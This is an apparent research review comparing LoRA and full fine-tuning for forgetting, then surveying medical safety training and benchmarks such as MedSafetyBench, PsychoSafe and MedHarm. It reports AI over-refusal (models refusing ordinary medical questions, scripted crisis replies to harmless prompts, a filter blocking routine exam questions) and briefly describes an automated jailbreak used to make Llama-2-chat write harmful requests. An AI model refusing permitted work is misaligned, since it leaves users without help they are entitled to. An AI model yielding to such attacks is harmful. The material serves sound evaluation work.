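In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a general model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on programming and on mathematics. They attached LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256. For both LoRA and full fine-tuning, they searched for the best learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step.

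The measure of forgetting is the average score on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The table shows this average after instruction tuning on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers.

| Passes through the data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
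|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.651 | 0.659 | 0.579 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| 8 | 0.646 | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.446 |
| 16 | 0.609 | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.414 |

Random guessing would score about 0.33, and the scores of the lightly trained LoRA models suggest that Llama 2 started near 0.65. After 16 passes, the model had lost roughly three quarters of its margin over guessing with full fine-tuning and a little under half with LoRA at rank 64. Sixteen passes is a lot of training, and after just one, full fine-tuning had lowered the score by about five points, while LoRA had done no visible damage at any rank.

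The lower ranks also learned less. After four passes, LoRA solved 35.8% of HumanEval's 164 short Python exercises at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning. The best evidence in the four studies that LoRA can protect general ability without giving up the new skill comes from comparing models with about equal skill. LoRA at rank 256 reached 49.8% after four passes, with a general score of 0.631. Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 49.7%, and by then its general score was 0.446.

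The mathematics results are much less favourable to LoRA. The training data were 395,000 question-answer pairs rewritten from school and competition problems. After 16 passes, the general scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 with full fine-tuning. After two passes, full fine-tuning solved 64.1% of the word problems in GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, and had a general score of 0.599. LoRA at rank 256 had the same general score after four passes but solved only 62.5%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is.

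*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about the same amount of forgetting. It similarly suggests that this is because its base models could already translate well. If so, LoRA's advantage shows up mainly when training changes the model's behavior a lot.

Biderman and colleagues also trained on raw text instead of questions and answers. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, LoRA at rank 256 had a general score of 0.617 and full fine-tuning had 0.545, a gap of 7.2 points. But LoRA solved only 22.4% of HumanEval problems. Full fine-tuning had solved about as many (21.8%) after 4 billion tokens, when its general score was still 0.599. At similar coding skill, the gap was therefore 1.8 points, and LoRA needed five times as much text to reach that skill.

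The experiment closest to ordinary assistant training used Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science, maths and code. Forgetting was mild with either method. After two passes through the data, full fine-tuning had the best general score, 0.660, against 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA. After six passes, its score had dropped to 0.621, while the LoRA models scored 0.629 to 0.657.

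#### An objection about learning rates

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that LoRA's advantage depends on testing each method at only one learning rate, the one that best teaches the new skill. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, and the paper reports that some fully fine-tuned version always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. It could reproduce the 2024 pattern by using one rate per method.

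These experiments used the same optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into weight changes) for fine-tuning as for pretraining, which the paper recommends to reduce forgetting. A hospital that downloads a model may not know which optimiser its developer used. The objection is still a good one, because "LoRA forgets less" describes how the two methods behave at common settings, and a careful developer might get the same protection from full fine-tuning.

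### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of forgetting in the weight matrices. They reused the Llama 2 models from the code and maths experiments and trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on six classification tasks.

Their method relies on singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

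$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how far the input points in the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by a strength $\sigma_i$, and outputs that amount in the direction $u_i$. The pieces with the largest strengths have the most influence on what the matrix does. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the strong pieces that pretraining left behind. LoRA often adds strong pieces that resemble nothing in the original matrix, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call their directions intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction $y$ in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

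$$\max_i\, |\cos(y, u_i)| < \varepsilon$$

for every direction $u_i$ in the original matrix. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the researchers choose the threshold $\varepsilon$.

A vector can differ from every $u_i$ even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, with each one. LoRA can easily produce such a vector, because everything it learns has to fit into the few pieces it adds to the matrix. If one of these pieces points in an unrelated direction and grows stronger than the existing ones, it becomes an intruder at the top of the list. Intruders appeared in the Llama 2 models at ranks up to 256, but were absent from a maths model with a rank of 2,048.

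Models with more intruders tended to forget more. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one task at several learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97. The correlation was weaker in the Llama 2 models, at 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either case.

To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, they shrank the strongest one in each matrix by multiplying its strength by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the maths model with rank 256, $\lambda = 0.3$ removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit doesn't come from weakening just any strong direction.

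The repair lowers performance more at low rank, which the paper's summary of a "minimal drop" leaves out. At rank 16, the same $\lambda$ removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered maths accuracy by 15%. A weaker setting, $\lambda = 0.7$, removed 28.2% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 2.7%. At low rank, the intruder dimensions seem to hold part of the new skill.

#### When LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning

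With ordinary settings, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six RoBERTa tasks. Both reached about the same accuracy, so LoRA can't have forgotten less just because it learned less. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on the new task.

The scaling constant $\alpha$ also affects forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, the models had fewer intruders and forgot less than with $\alpha$ fixed at 8. The fixed value concentrated the update in fewer directions. Accuracy on the new task was similar with both settings, so a developer who measured only that would miss the difference in forgetting.

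LoRA also did worse when training continued from one task to the next. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each task and starting a new adapter for the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell much faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions to the weights. A hospital that merges a new revision into its model every few months would be doing much the same thing. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate.

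### Four tasks in a row on BERT

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, got nearly the opposite result. BERT learned four classification tasks from GLUE in order: RTE, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), CoLA and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive). LoRA had a rank of 8 and changed only the query and value matrices. For each of the first three tasks, forgetting is the accuracy just after training on it minus the accuracy at the end of the sequence, and the study averages the three:

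$$\bar F = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(a_i^{\text{just after}} - a_i^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Over five runs with different random seeds, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model was more accurate at the end, averaging 64.5% over the four tasks against 59.5% for LoRA.

These figures show roughly how much each model initially learned. A model can't yet have forgotten the last of the four tasks, so its average accuracy just after training on each task equals its final average plus three quarters of the forgetting. That gives about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the most common label would also score about 60% on these tasks, so the LoRA model seems to have learned very little that it could forget.

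The likely cause is the learning rate. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, while Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. In the sequential experiment where LoRA forgot more, the training recipe set the rate at 0.00015 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning.

Pandey also froze different amounts of BERT. Forgetting was 14.8% when only the top two layers were trained, 3.1% when only the classification head was trained, and 2.6% with LoRA in every layer. It dropped sharply once about 95% of the weights were frozen. Pandey takes this as a sign that freezing protects the earlier tasks and that low rank adds little by itself. That may be right, but versions that trained fewer weights at the same learning rate may have forgotten less because they learned less.

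In a longer run with six tasks, average forgetting with LoRA was only 5.6%, but accuracy on MRPC fell by about 36 points. A medical developer who reported only the average might not notice that the model had become useless at one job, such as checking drug interactions.

### New answers to medical exam questions

Of the four comparisons, only *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses medical data. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general model, on 1,272 questions from MedQA, and it got 568 right. They then trained it for 25 passes on the 704 it got wrong and retested it on all 1,272. They did the same with three general tests: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. LoRA had a rank of 16 and changed only the attention matrices.

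In the table, "learned" is the share of previously wrong answers that became right, and "forgotten" is the share of previously right answers that became wrong.

| Test | Learned, LoRA | Learned, full | Forgotten, LoRA | Forgotten, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 27.4% | 27.1% | 50.4% | 46.5% |
| MMLU | 24.8% | 24.8% | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.1% | 32.1% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.6% | 31.6% | 19.9% | 19.8% |

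After LoRA training, the model missed 286 (50.4%) of the 568 MedQA questions it used to get right, compared with 264 after full fine-tuning. Many of the 568 correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so the model didn't lose half of its medical knowledge. By the chance formula, luck could account for about half of the changes with either method. Across all four tests, the model missed 705 questions it used to get right after LoRA training and 703 after full fine-tuning, so LoRA gave no protection against forgetting when the model learned the same amount with both methods.

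Training with LoRA on medical questions also lowered the model's accuracy on the whole medical question set, from 44.7% to 37.3%. The model correctly answered 193 questions it had missed before training, but missed 286 it had previously answered correctly.

Yang and colleagues explain the losses through gradients. A question's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the model's answer worse, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Learning the new answers therefore helps with an old question if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as those of the new questions, and harms the old answer if it points the opposite way. Among the old MedQA questions with opposing gradients, the forgetting rate under full fine-tuning was 62.8% for the third with the strongest conflict and 20.6% for the third with the weakest.

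This may be an unusually hard test for any method, because the model's preferred answer was wrong in every training example. Besides teaching 704 separate facts, such data could teach a model to avoid its preferred answer in general.

The optimiser also had a larger effect than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The comparison used plain gradient descent. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and is much more common, full fine-tuning learned all 704 new answers and forgot only 31.9% of the old ones. The comparison didn't test LoRA with Adam, so LoRA might do better with it.

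### Why the results differ

How much each method learned explains a good part of the disagreement. LoRA looked best on BERT, where it had learned almost nothing, and lost its advantage on MedQA, where the researchers matched the two methods. But LoRA at rank 256 forgot far less than full fine-tuning at equal coding skill, so the amount learned can't explain all of the disagreement.

The size of the weight change also matters, and a high learning rate or long training increases it. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) derives an upper limit on how well the new weights can still fit the pretraining data, and this limit falls as the adapter's singular values grow. The limit is loose because it depends on the weight direction to which the model is least sensitive, and in a large network that sensitivity is often close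 to zero. The paper's experiment is more convincing. As RoBERTa trained with LoRA on a sentence-similarity task, the adapter's largest singular value rose and accuracy on pretraining text fell.

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) adds the number of layers as a factor in forgetting. It studies a simplified transformer that has only attention and uses the same matrices in every layer. In this model, small random updates mostly cancel out across the layers, but above a certain size they accumulate and shift the final vectors. A small but consistent update can also shift them if the model is deep enough, because each layer passes its error on to the next.

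They checked these predictions on Qwen3-0.6B. When they added random matrices to the model, the loss on ordinary text depended on the size of the addition, not its rank. During LoRA training, the first layer whose vectors differed from the original by more than 20% moved from about layer 28, near the end of the model, to about layer 16. Rank also mattered in trained updates, which the theory doesn't fully explain.

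A low rank probably has two opposing effects on forgetting. It limits how much the model can learn and therefore how much it can lose, which fits the code results. It also restricts the update to a few directions, which encourages intruder dimensions, and low ranks caused the most forgetting when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row. Even a small adapter may disturb the model a lot if the learning rate is high. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found something similar in a comparison of six adapter methods. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings but the highest in one of the other three, which the paper links to an unusually high learning rate.

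The effect of the training data's content is harder to isolate. Training on mixed assistant data caused little forgetting, while training on new answers to exam questions caused a lot. Assistant data mostly teaches a model to use what it knows in conversation, whereas the new exam answers train it to replace answers it already gives. But the two experiments also used different models, optimisers and tests, and none of the four studies compared new facts with new behaviour while keeping everything else the same.

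### A short refusal or deferral run

None of the four studies trained a model to refuse or defer, so applying their results to either is inference. A short LoRA run that teaches refusal will probably do little harm to general knowledge. A thousand refusals of 300 tokens each come to 0.3 million tokens, about 1/240 of the programming data that Llama 2 trained on in one pass without visible loss of general knowledge. Learning to refuse also requires few new facts, because a capable model can usually already tell that a nurse who wants to hide a missed insulin dose is asking for something improper. This expectation assumes a moderate learning rate and few passes, since a high learning rate or many passes can change the weights a lot even when the dataset is small.

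It is less clear whether LoRA would do better than full fine-tuning here. The maths and translation results suggest that the two do about equally well when the new task is close to what the model already does. But LoRA did better in two studies that trained general models to refuse. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA avoided the "safety tax", a loss of reasoning ability after safety training, in maths, science and coding tests. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also found a better balance between safety and general performance with LoRA, although the LoRA models were trained on safety data alone and some of the fully fine-tuned models had general data mixed in.

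Deferral training is riskier than refusal training because its examples are full of clinical detail, and many of them replace an answer the model would have given, such as a warfarin dose, with a handover to the clinic. That resembles the MedQA experiment, where changing one set of medical answers damaged others. Mixing in ordinary medical questions that the model already answers well should help. When Yang and colleagues added half of the old MedQA questions to the training data for full fine-tuning, forgetting on the other half fell from 50.4% to 20.4%, but the model learned 124 new answers instead of 208. A model trained this way to defer might similarly miss some deferrals.

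The general tests in these studies would also miss the most obvious side effect of refusal training, which is that the model may refuse questions it should answer. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge compare the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of answers, so the model never writes a reply that could be a refusal. A model that refused every question from an emergency nurse could still score as well as before on all three. To detect this, a developer would need to have the model write replies to ordinary clinical questions before and after training, and count both the answers that became wrong and those that became refusals.

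## MedSafetyBench: teaching medical models to refuse with a small adapter

The most direct test of whether an adapter can teach a medical model to refuse is a short LoRA run much like the one just described. In *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 1,800 unethical medical requests, trained adapters on refusals of half of them and tested the models on the other half. The models had complied with many of these requests before training and refused nearly all of them afterward. Han and colleagues report that the models' scores on medical exams held up, but they didn't check whether the models had also started to refuse ordinary questions.

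### Requests that break medical ethics

The American Medical Association (AMA) has nine principles of medical ethics, on matters such as honesty, confidentiality and access to care. Han and colleagues call a model medically safe if its output is accurate and consistent with these principles. For test material, they had language models write requests that violate each principle. Examples include how a physician could manipulate laboratory results to cover up an error and how to exploit a patient's emotions to get consent for unnecessary surgery.

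GPT-4 wrote 900 of the requests, 100 for each principle, with instructions to use medical terms. Llama-2-7b-chat, a general model that Meta had trained to be safe, wrote the other 900. It refused at first, so the researchers used an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. Llama's requests contain less jargon and cover the principles less evenly, from 48 about a physician's freedom to choose patients to 128 about responsibility to the patient. GPT-4 then wrote a refusal for every request, usually an apology followed by a sentence or two on why the request is unethical. The researchers checked the requests and refusals by hand and edited the poor ones.

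MedSafetyBench splits its 1,800 pairs at random into 900 for training and 900 for testing, each with equal numbers from the two models. This makes the test fairly easy, because the same two models wrote the training and test requests from the same prompts.

Twenty-five doctors each judged 25 of the requests, and in 567 of the 625 cases (91%) they found a violation of at least one principle. Of the 58 requests that one doctor accepted, another doctor considered 18 unethical. Others are mild, such as a request for funny comparisons between a patient's symptoms and fictional characters. If the training half contains the same share, about 80 of its 900 examples trained the model to refuse something that a doctor considered acceptable.

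### How the models behaved before training

Han and colleagues had GPT-3.5 read each request and its reply, then score the reply from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the tested model declined or redirected the conversation to something acceptable, and 5 means it complied fully and ignored the AMA principles.

Medalpaca-7b, a medical model with 7 billion weights, fully complied with 127 of the 450 test requests written by GPT-4 and fully refused 169. Llama-2-7b-chat fully complied with none and refused 447. Medalpaca did better on the plainer requests written by Llama 2, fully complying with 64 and refusing 318. Medical vocabulary seems to make a harmful request harder to recognise, or at least to make a medical model more willing to answer it.

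Medalpaca's developers started from the first Llama, which had no safety training and complied fully with 149 of the same GPT-4 requests. So although medical training can weaken a model's refusals, that isn't what happened to Medalpaca, and the comparison with Llama-2-7b-chat mostly shows how a model behaves when it was never trained to refuse.

The score measures compliance, so a useless reply can look like a safe one. Pythia-12b, a general model with no safety training, scored 1 on 301 of the 450 requests, far more than Medalpaca did, probably because models like this often ramble on from a question instead of answering it.

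### A run of 21 updates

Han and colleagues trained Medalpaca-7b, Medalpaca-13b and Meditron-7b, leaving out the 70-billion-weight models to save computing. They attached LoRA with a rank of 4 to the query and value matrices in attention. The models with 7 billion weights have 32 layers, and both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. LoRA's two thin matrices therefore add 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 weights in each place, and in total

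$$32 \times 2 \times 32{,}768 = 2{,}097{,}152$$

This is about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the model. They would fit in a file of about 4 megabytes.

The learning rate was 0.0001 and the batch size 128, which means that the training software looked at 128 examples before each change to the weights. The models went through the 900 examples three times, so the number of changes was about

$$\frac{3 \times 900}{128} \approx 21$$

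Developers still use very similar settings. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which tries to reduce over-refusal in general models, uses the same learning rate and batch size for its safety training, with an adapter rank of 8 and three or four passes through the training data.

The researchers trained each model separately on the 900 medical examples, on 900 general ones (such as refusals to help with kidnapping) and on all 1,800. They also tested the models on 330 general harmful requests. The table gives each model's average score before training, calculated from the published counts, and how far that score fell after training. The medical requests in the table are the 450 that GPT-4 wrote.

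| Model | Test requests | Score before | Drop, general examples | Drop, medical examples | Drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medalpaca-7b | Medical | 2.67 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Medalpaca-7b | General | 3.59 | 1.93 | 2.08 | 2.55 |
| Medalpaca-13b | Medical | 2.73 | 0.74 | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| Medalpaca-13b | General | 3.37 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Meditron-7b | Medical | 2.98 | 1.57 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
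| Meditron-7b | General | 2.87 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 1.83 |

The lowest possible score is 1. After training on both sets, all three models scored within about 0.05 of that minimum on both tests, and Meditron-7b did so after training on the medical examples alone. On the requests written by Llama 2, scores dropped less, by 0.55 to 1.11, because the models started closer to 1.

The most convincing results come from training on one kind of request and testing on another. A model trained only on general refusals became much safer on medical requests, and the reverse was also true, so the adapters learned more than a list of forbidden medical topics. In all three models, the medical examples worked better than the general ones even on general requests. One possible reason is that the medical refusals, written by GPT-4, mostly open with the same apology, which a model can learn in 21 updates, while the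 general refusals came from GPT-3.5 and may vary more. After training on the general set, Meditron-7b answered a request to spread misinformation about a competitor with advice about honesty and never plainly declined.

Han and colleagues also trained versions on smaller sets, starting at 200 examples and adding 200 at a time. Harmfulness fell as the number of examples grew, but the number of updates grew too. Two hundred examples give only about five updates, so the smaller sets may have done worse because training stopped so soon. A hospital deciding how many refusals to write would learn more from a comparison of five updates and 21 updates on the same 200 examples. The same problem affects the combined set, which had twice as many examples and updates as either set alone.

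### What the exam scores leave out

To see whether refusal training had damaged medical knowledge, the researchers gave the models four exams before and after.

| Exam | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | US medical licensing |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Indian medical entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Yes, no or maybe, based on research abstracts |
| MMLU-Medical | 1,871 | Nine subjects, including anatomy and genetics |

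MedSafetyBench reports that all three models kept their accuracy on all four exams with each training set. This is consistent with the forgetting experiments, given so few updates at a moderate learning rate. The evidence is less exact than the evidence on refusals, because the paper shows the exam results only as charts and all 45 of its significance tests concern harmfulness. A collapse would be visible in the charts, but a loss of about a point on one exam could easily go unnoticed.

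The format of the exams also makes refusals unlikely. Each question came after three solved examples, which prompt the model to answer in the same way. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which gave models false medical evidence, shows how strong this effect can be. Without this evidence, the models mostly kept to the required answer format even for potentially hazardous questions. A check of 1,600 answers, some with the false evidence and some without, found no refusals. The medical exams could therefore miss over-refusal, as could the general tests in the forgetting studies.

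### The missing test for over-refusal

Han and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. All 900 training examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and none pairs an ordinary question with an answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of 1 on every harmful request, and Meditron-7b scored about 1 after medical training. The exams make it unlikely that the models refused everything, but they are weak evidence of how the models handle harmless questions that sound dangerous.

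A suitable test isn't hard to build. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for healthcare models, gives a language model a clinical passage and has it write five questions that are medically safe but contain words like "overdose", "kill" or "fatal". They might ask for the definition of a lethal dose of morphine, or how to honour an unconscious patient's wish not to be resuscitated. Chen et al. (2025), in *CARES*, found that many leading models complied with subtly reworded harmful requests and also refused safe ones with unusual phrasing. *CARES* has more than 18,000 prompts at four levels of harm, so it can show how harmful a request must be before a model refuses it, whereas MedSafetyBench contains only harmful requests.

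The adapters may have done little damage here. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports that general models often refused harmless instructions after full fine-tuning on safety data alone, whereas LoRA training on refusals did little harm to their general performance. But those models already had good instruction training, and a weaker medical model may be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

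Over-refusal in current models varies widely by subject, so a low average can hide high refusal rates on some subjects. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, or about two in 3,600. GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which used 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. But in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight benchmarks. On MedQA, its refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. A hospital that had tested Fable 5 only on mental-health conversations would not have seen these higher refusal rates.

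### Why these refusals don't teach deferral

A man on warfarin who asks whether to halve tonight's tablet needs to be referred to his clinic. His question isn't unethical, and none of the 900 training examples resembles it. An adapter trained on those examples may leave the model's answer unchanged, in which case the model could still give him a dose. If the adapter does change the answer, the model may apologise and call the question unethical.

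Under one of the AMA's nine principles, physicians should obtain consultation when needed, which is close to deferral. But Han and colleagues used each principle to create requests that would violate it. A model trained this way learns to refuse a doctor who wants help avoiding a consultation, but it is not trained to recognise when it needs one itself.

A model can often recognise an unethical request from its wording alone, but deferral depends on whether the evidence is good enough, and models can completely miss problems with evidence. The false evidence in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* often misled the models, and their safety training didn't prevent this.

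### PsychoSafe: refusals that offer help

Even when refusing is right, a bare refusal can be the wrong reply, for instance when someone asks about ways to hurt themselves. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted refusals that also support the person. They collected 8,019 harmful prompts about suicide and self-harm, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. The reply to each prompt declines warmly, suggests a small step such as a grounding exercise, gives details of a helpline or other service, and ends with encouragement. The replies are much less varied than the prompts because they all derive from 14 handwritten replies based on methods such as psychological first aid.

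Barmina and colleagues did use an adapter, training Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, with rank-1 LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. With 7,019 training examples, batches of four and five passes through the data, this took nearly 8,800 updates, compared with 21 in the MedSafetyBench run. Each example also included reasoning that another model had written to lead up to the reply.

They compared the adapter with a long system prompt that describes the same kind of reply and lists helplines. A language model scored the replies from both methods on 500 held-out prompts.

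| | Refused | Pointed to help | Fit the person's situation (1–5) | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| With the long prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| With the adapter | 100% | 99.8% | 3.37 | 82.7 |

The adapter was more reliable than the prompt, but the prompt produced better replies. The adapted model tended to give a scripted crisis reply, sometimes to people who had asked something factual or harmless. It also replied to some victims and witnesses as if they were planning violence. This is probably because training rewarded the model for reproducing fourteen template replies and included few examples of replies adapted to the person.

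The adapted model also lost some general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 84.4% to 80.2%, while its HellaSwag score barely changed. This is a notable loss for an adapter of the smallest possible rank, and it supports the earlier finding that a low rank alone doesn't prevent forgetting. The long prompt lowered the HellaSwag score from 62.1% with a minimal prompt to 57.1%, but didn't lower the MMLU score.

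#### Refusals outside the five domains

Unlike Han and colleagues, Barmina and colleagues tested for over-refusal, using XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. The adapter reduced refusals of the safe prompts from 13.2% to 3.6%, but it also reduced refusals of the unsafe ones from 59.0% to 17.0%. The researchers conclude that the model learned to refuse within its five domains and does not refuse most other requests. With the long prompt instead of the adapter, the model refused 78.5% of the unsafe prompts and 24.0% of the safe ones.

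This is hard to reconcile with their results on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories. After removing 37 requests that were also in the training data, they found that the original model complied with 17.1% of the rest and the adapted model with none, which would be surprising if the adapted model let most unfamiliar harmful requests through.

The scoring may be part of the explanation. Each benchmark used its own language model as a judge, and XSTest's was a small general model that sorts replies into compliance and refusal. It could have counted a warm reply full of helpline numbers as compliance. If it did, the low over-refusal rate is also unreliable, because the model gave crisis scripts to harmless questions too. People could check which explanation is right by reading a sample of the 450 replies. Until then, developers should assume that refusals learned in a few domains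 may not carry over to others.

### SafeMed-R1: clinicians and full fine-tuning

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) used no adapter in *SafeMed-R1*. They first updated all 32 billion weights of Qwen3-32B, a general model, by training it on Chinese medical exam questions with worked reasoning and on material about safety and ethics. They then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 adversarial prompts, such as demands for a prescription from users who tell the model to act as a doctor. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt and training favours the ones that score best.

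The project is unusual in how it checked its data. Over two months, 160 physicians, 90 percent of them residents, reviewed 362,130 candidate questions with their reasoning and kept 311,088. At least two licensed clinicians approved each one they kept. That comes to about 3,900 approvals per physician, or 65 a day with no days off, so many of the reviews must have been quick. The project stores the scores and edits for each question, so a hospital can look up who approved a piece of training data and what they changed.

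Ding and colleagues tested the result on MedSafetyBench, with three language models as judges instead of GPT-3.5. The average score fell from 1.33 for the original Qwen3-32B to 1.18 after supervised training and 1.10 after reinforcement learning. There was little room for improvement because by 2026 an ordinary general model already refused most of these requests. Average accuracy on Chinese medical exams rose from 77.7% to 79.6%, but the model was also trained on more than 300,000 exam questions, so this improvement doesn't show that refusal training is harmless.

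The three judges disagreed about some models. GPT-4o gave gpt-5-mini 1.64, one of the worst scores among the 12 models, while Qwen3-235B gave it 1.03, level with the best. That difference is more than twice SafeMed-R1's improvement. Small differences on this benchmark therefore mean little without several judges, and the original study had only one. The drops that Han and colleagues found were mostly well over a point, too large to dismiss as disagreement between judges.

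SafeMed-R1 has no over-refusal test either, but there is some evidence that it still helps with legitimate work. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist compared its answers with those of five junior doctors on 30 invented cases with a medication hazard, such as a toxic combination of heart drugs. They found no significant difference in correctness and rated SafeMed-R1 higher on medication safety and usefulness. A model that refused too readily would probably have done badly on these cases, because they often involve overdoses and dangerous interactions.

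### High-risk medical questions in 2026

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, MedHarm, because current models do well on MedSafetyBench. MedHarm has 1,100 requests in ten categories, including covert poisoning, lethal drug interactions and harm to a fetus. About 40% sound as if they came from a professional, such as a toxicologist or clinician, so a model can't rely on crude wording to recognise them. A reply counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe medical content, even if that content is hedged.

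| Model | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% |
| Seven open medical models | 4.8% to 62.7% |

The two GPT models show that a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Nearly all of Grok's failures were on requests about chemical and biological weapons. It gave unsafe replies to 75.5% of those 110 requests, which accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.7 percentage points in its overall failure rate. The judge, another language model, disagreed with human reviewers on about 9% of a sample of 200 replies, so the smaller differences between models may not be real.

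Three of the seven medical models gave unsafe replies more than 60% of the time. They had either never learned to refuse such requests or lost that ability during medical training. Li and colleagues don't say which of the models used adapters, but they do find that the training data matters. The developers of Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B mixed safety examples into its medical training, and it gave unsafe replies to 23.9% of the requests, compared with 59.7% for its base model.

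MedHarm also measures safe helpfulness, which is high when a reply withholds the dangerous details but offers sound guidance, such as whom to contact. This is closer to deferral than anything in MedSafetyBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2% on its own. Putting Llama Guard, a separate filter, in front of it cut unsafe replies from 1.6% to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3% because the filter returned a bare refusal before the model could reply. The filter also blocked 74 of 1,000 ordinary MedQA questions.

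Li and colleagues gave those ordinary questions only to the filters, so MedHarm doesn't show whether GPT-5.3 can distinguish harmful questions from ordinary ones or just refuses readily. The closely related GPT-5.4 refused only twice in 3,600 in *HealMed*, which suggests that GPT-5.3 can distinguish them. There is no such second test for the medical models.

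## Guided deferral: handing uncertain medical reports to a clinician

In the MedHarm tests, Llama Guard returned bare refusals that gave the user nothing to act on. Guided deferral aims to be more helpful when the problem is uncertainty rather than harm. It sends the uncertain case to a clinician with the model's reasons for and against a diagnosis. *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes such a system for reports on spinal scans, trained with QLoRA, a memory-saving variant of LoRA. The adapter improved the model's answers but didn't teach it to defer, because a threshold outside the model selects the cases that go to a person.

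### From spinal reports to written guidance

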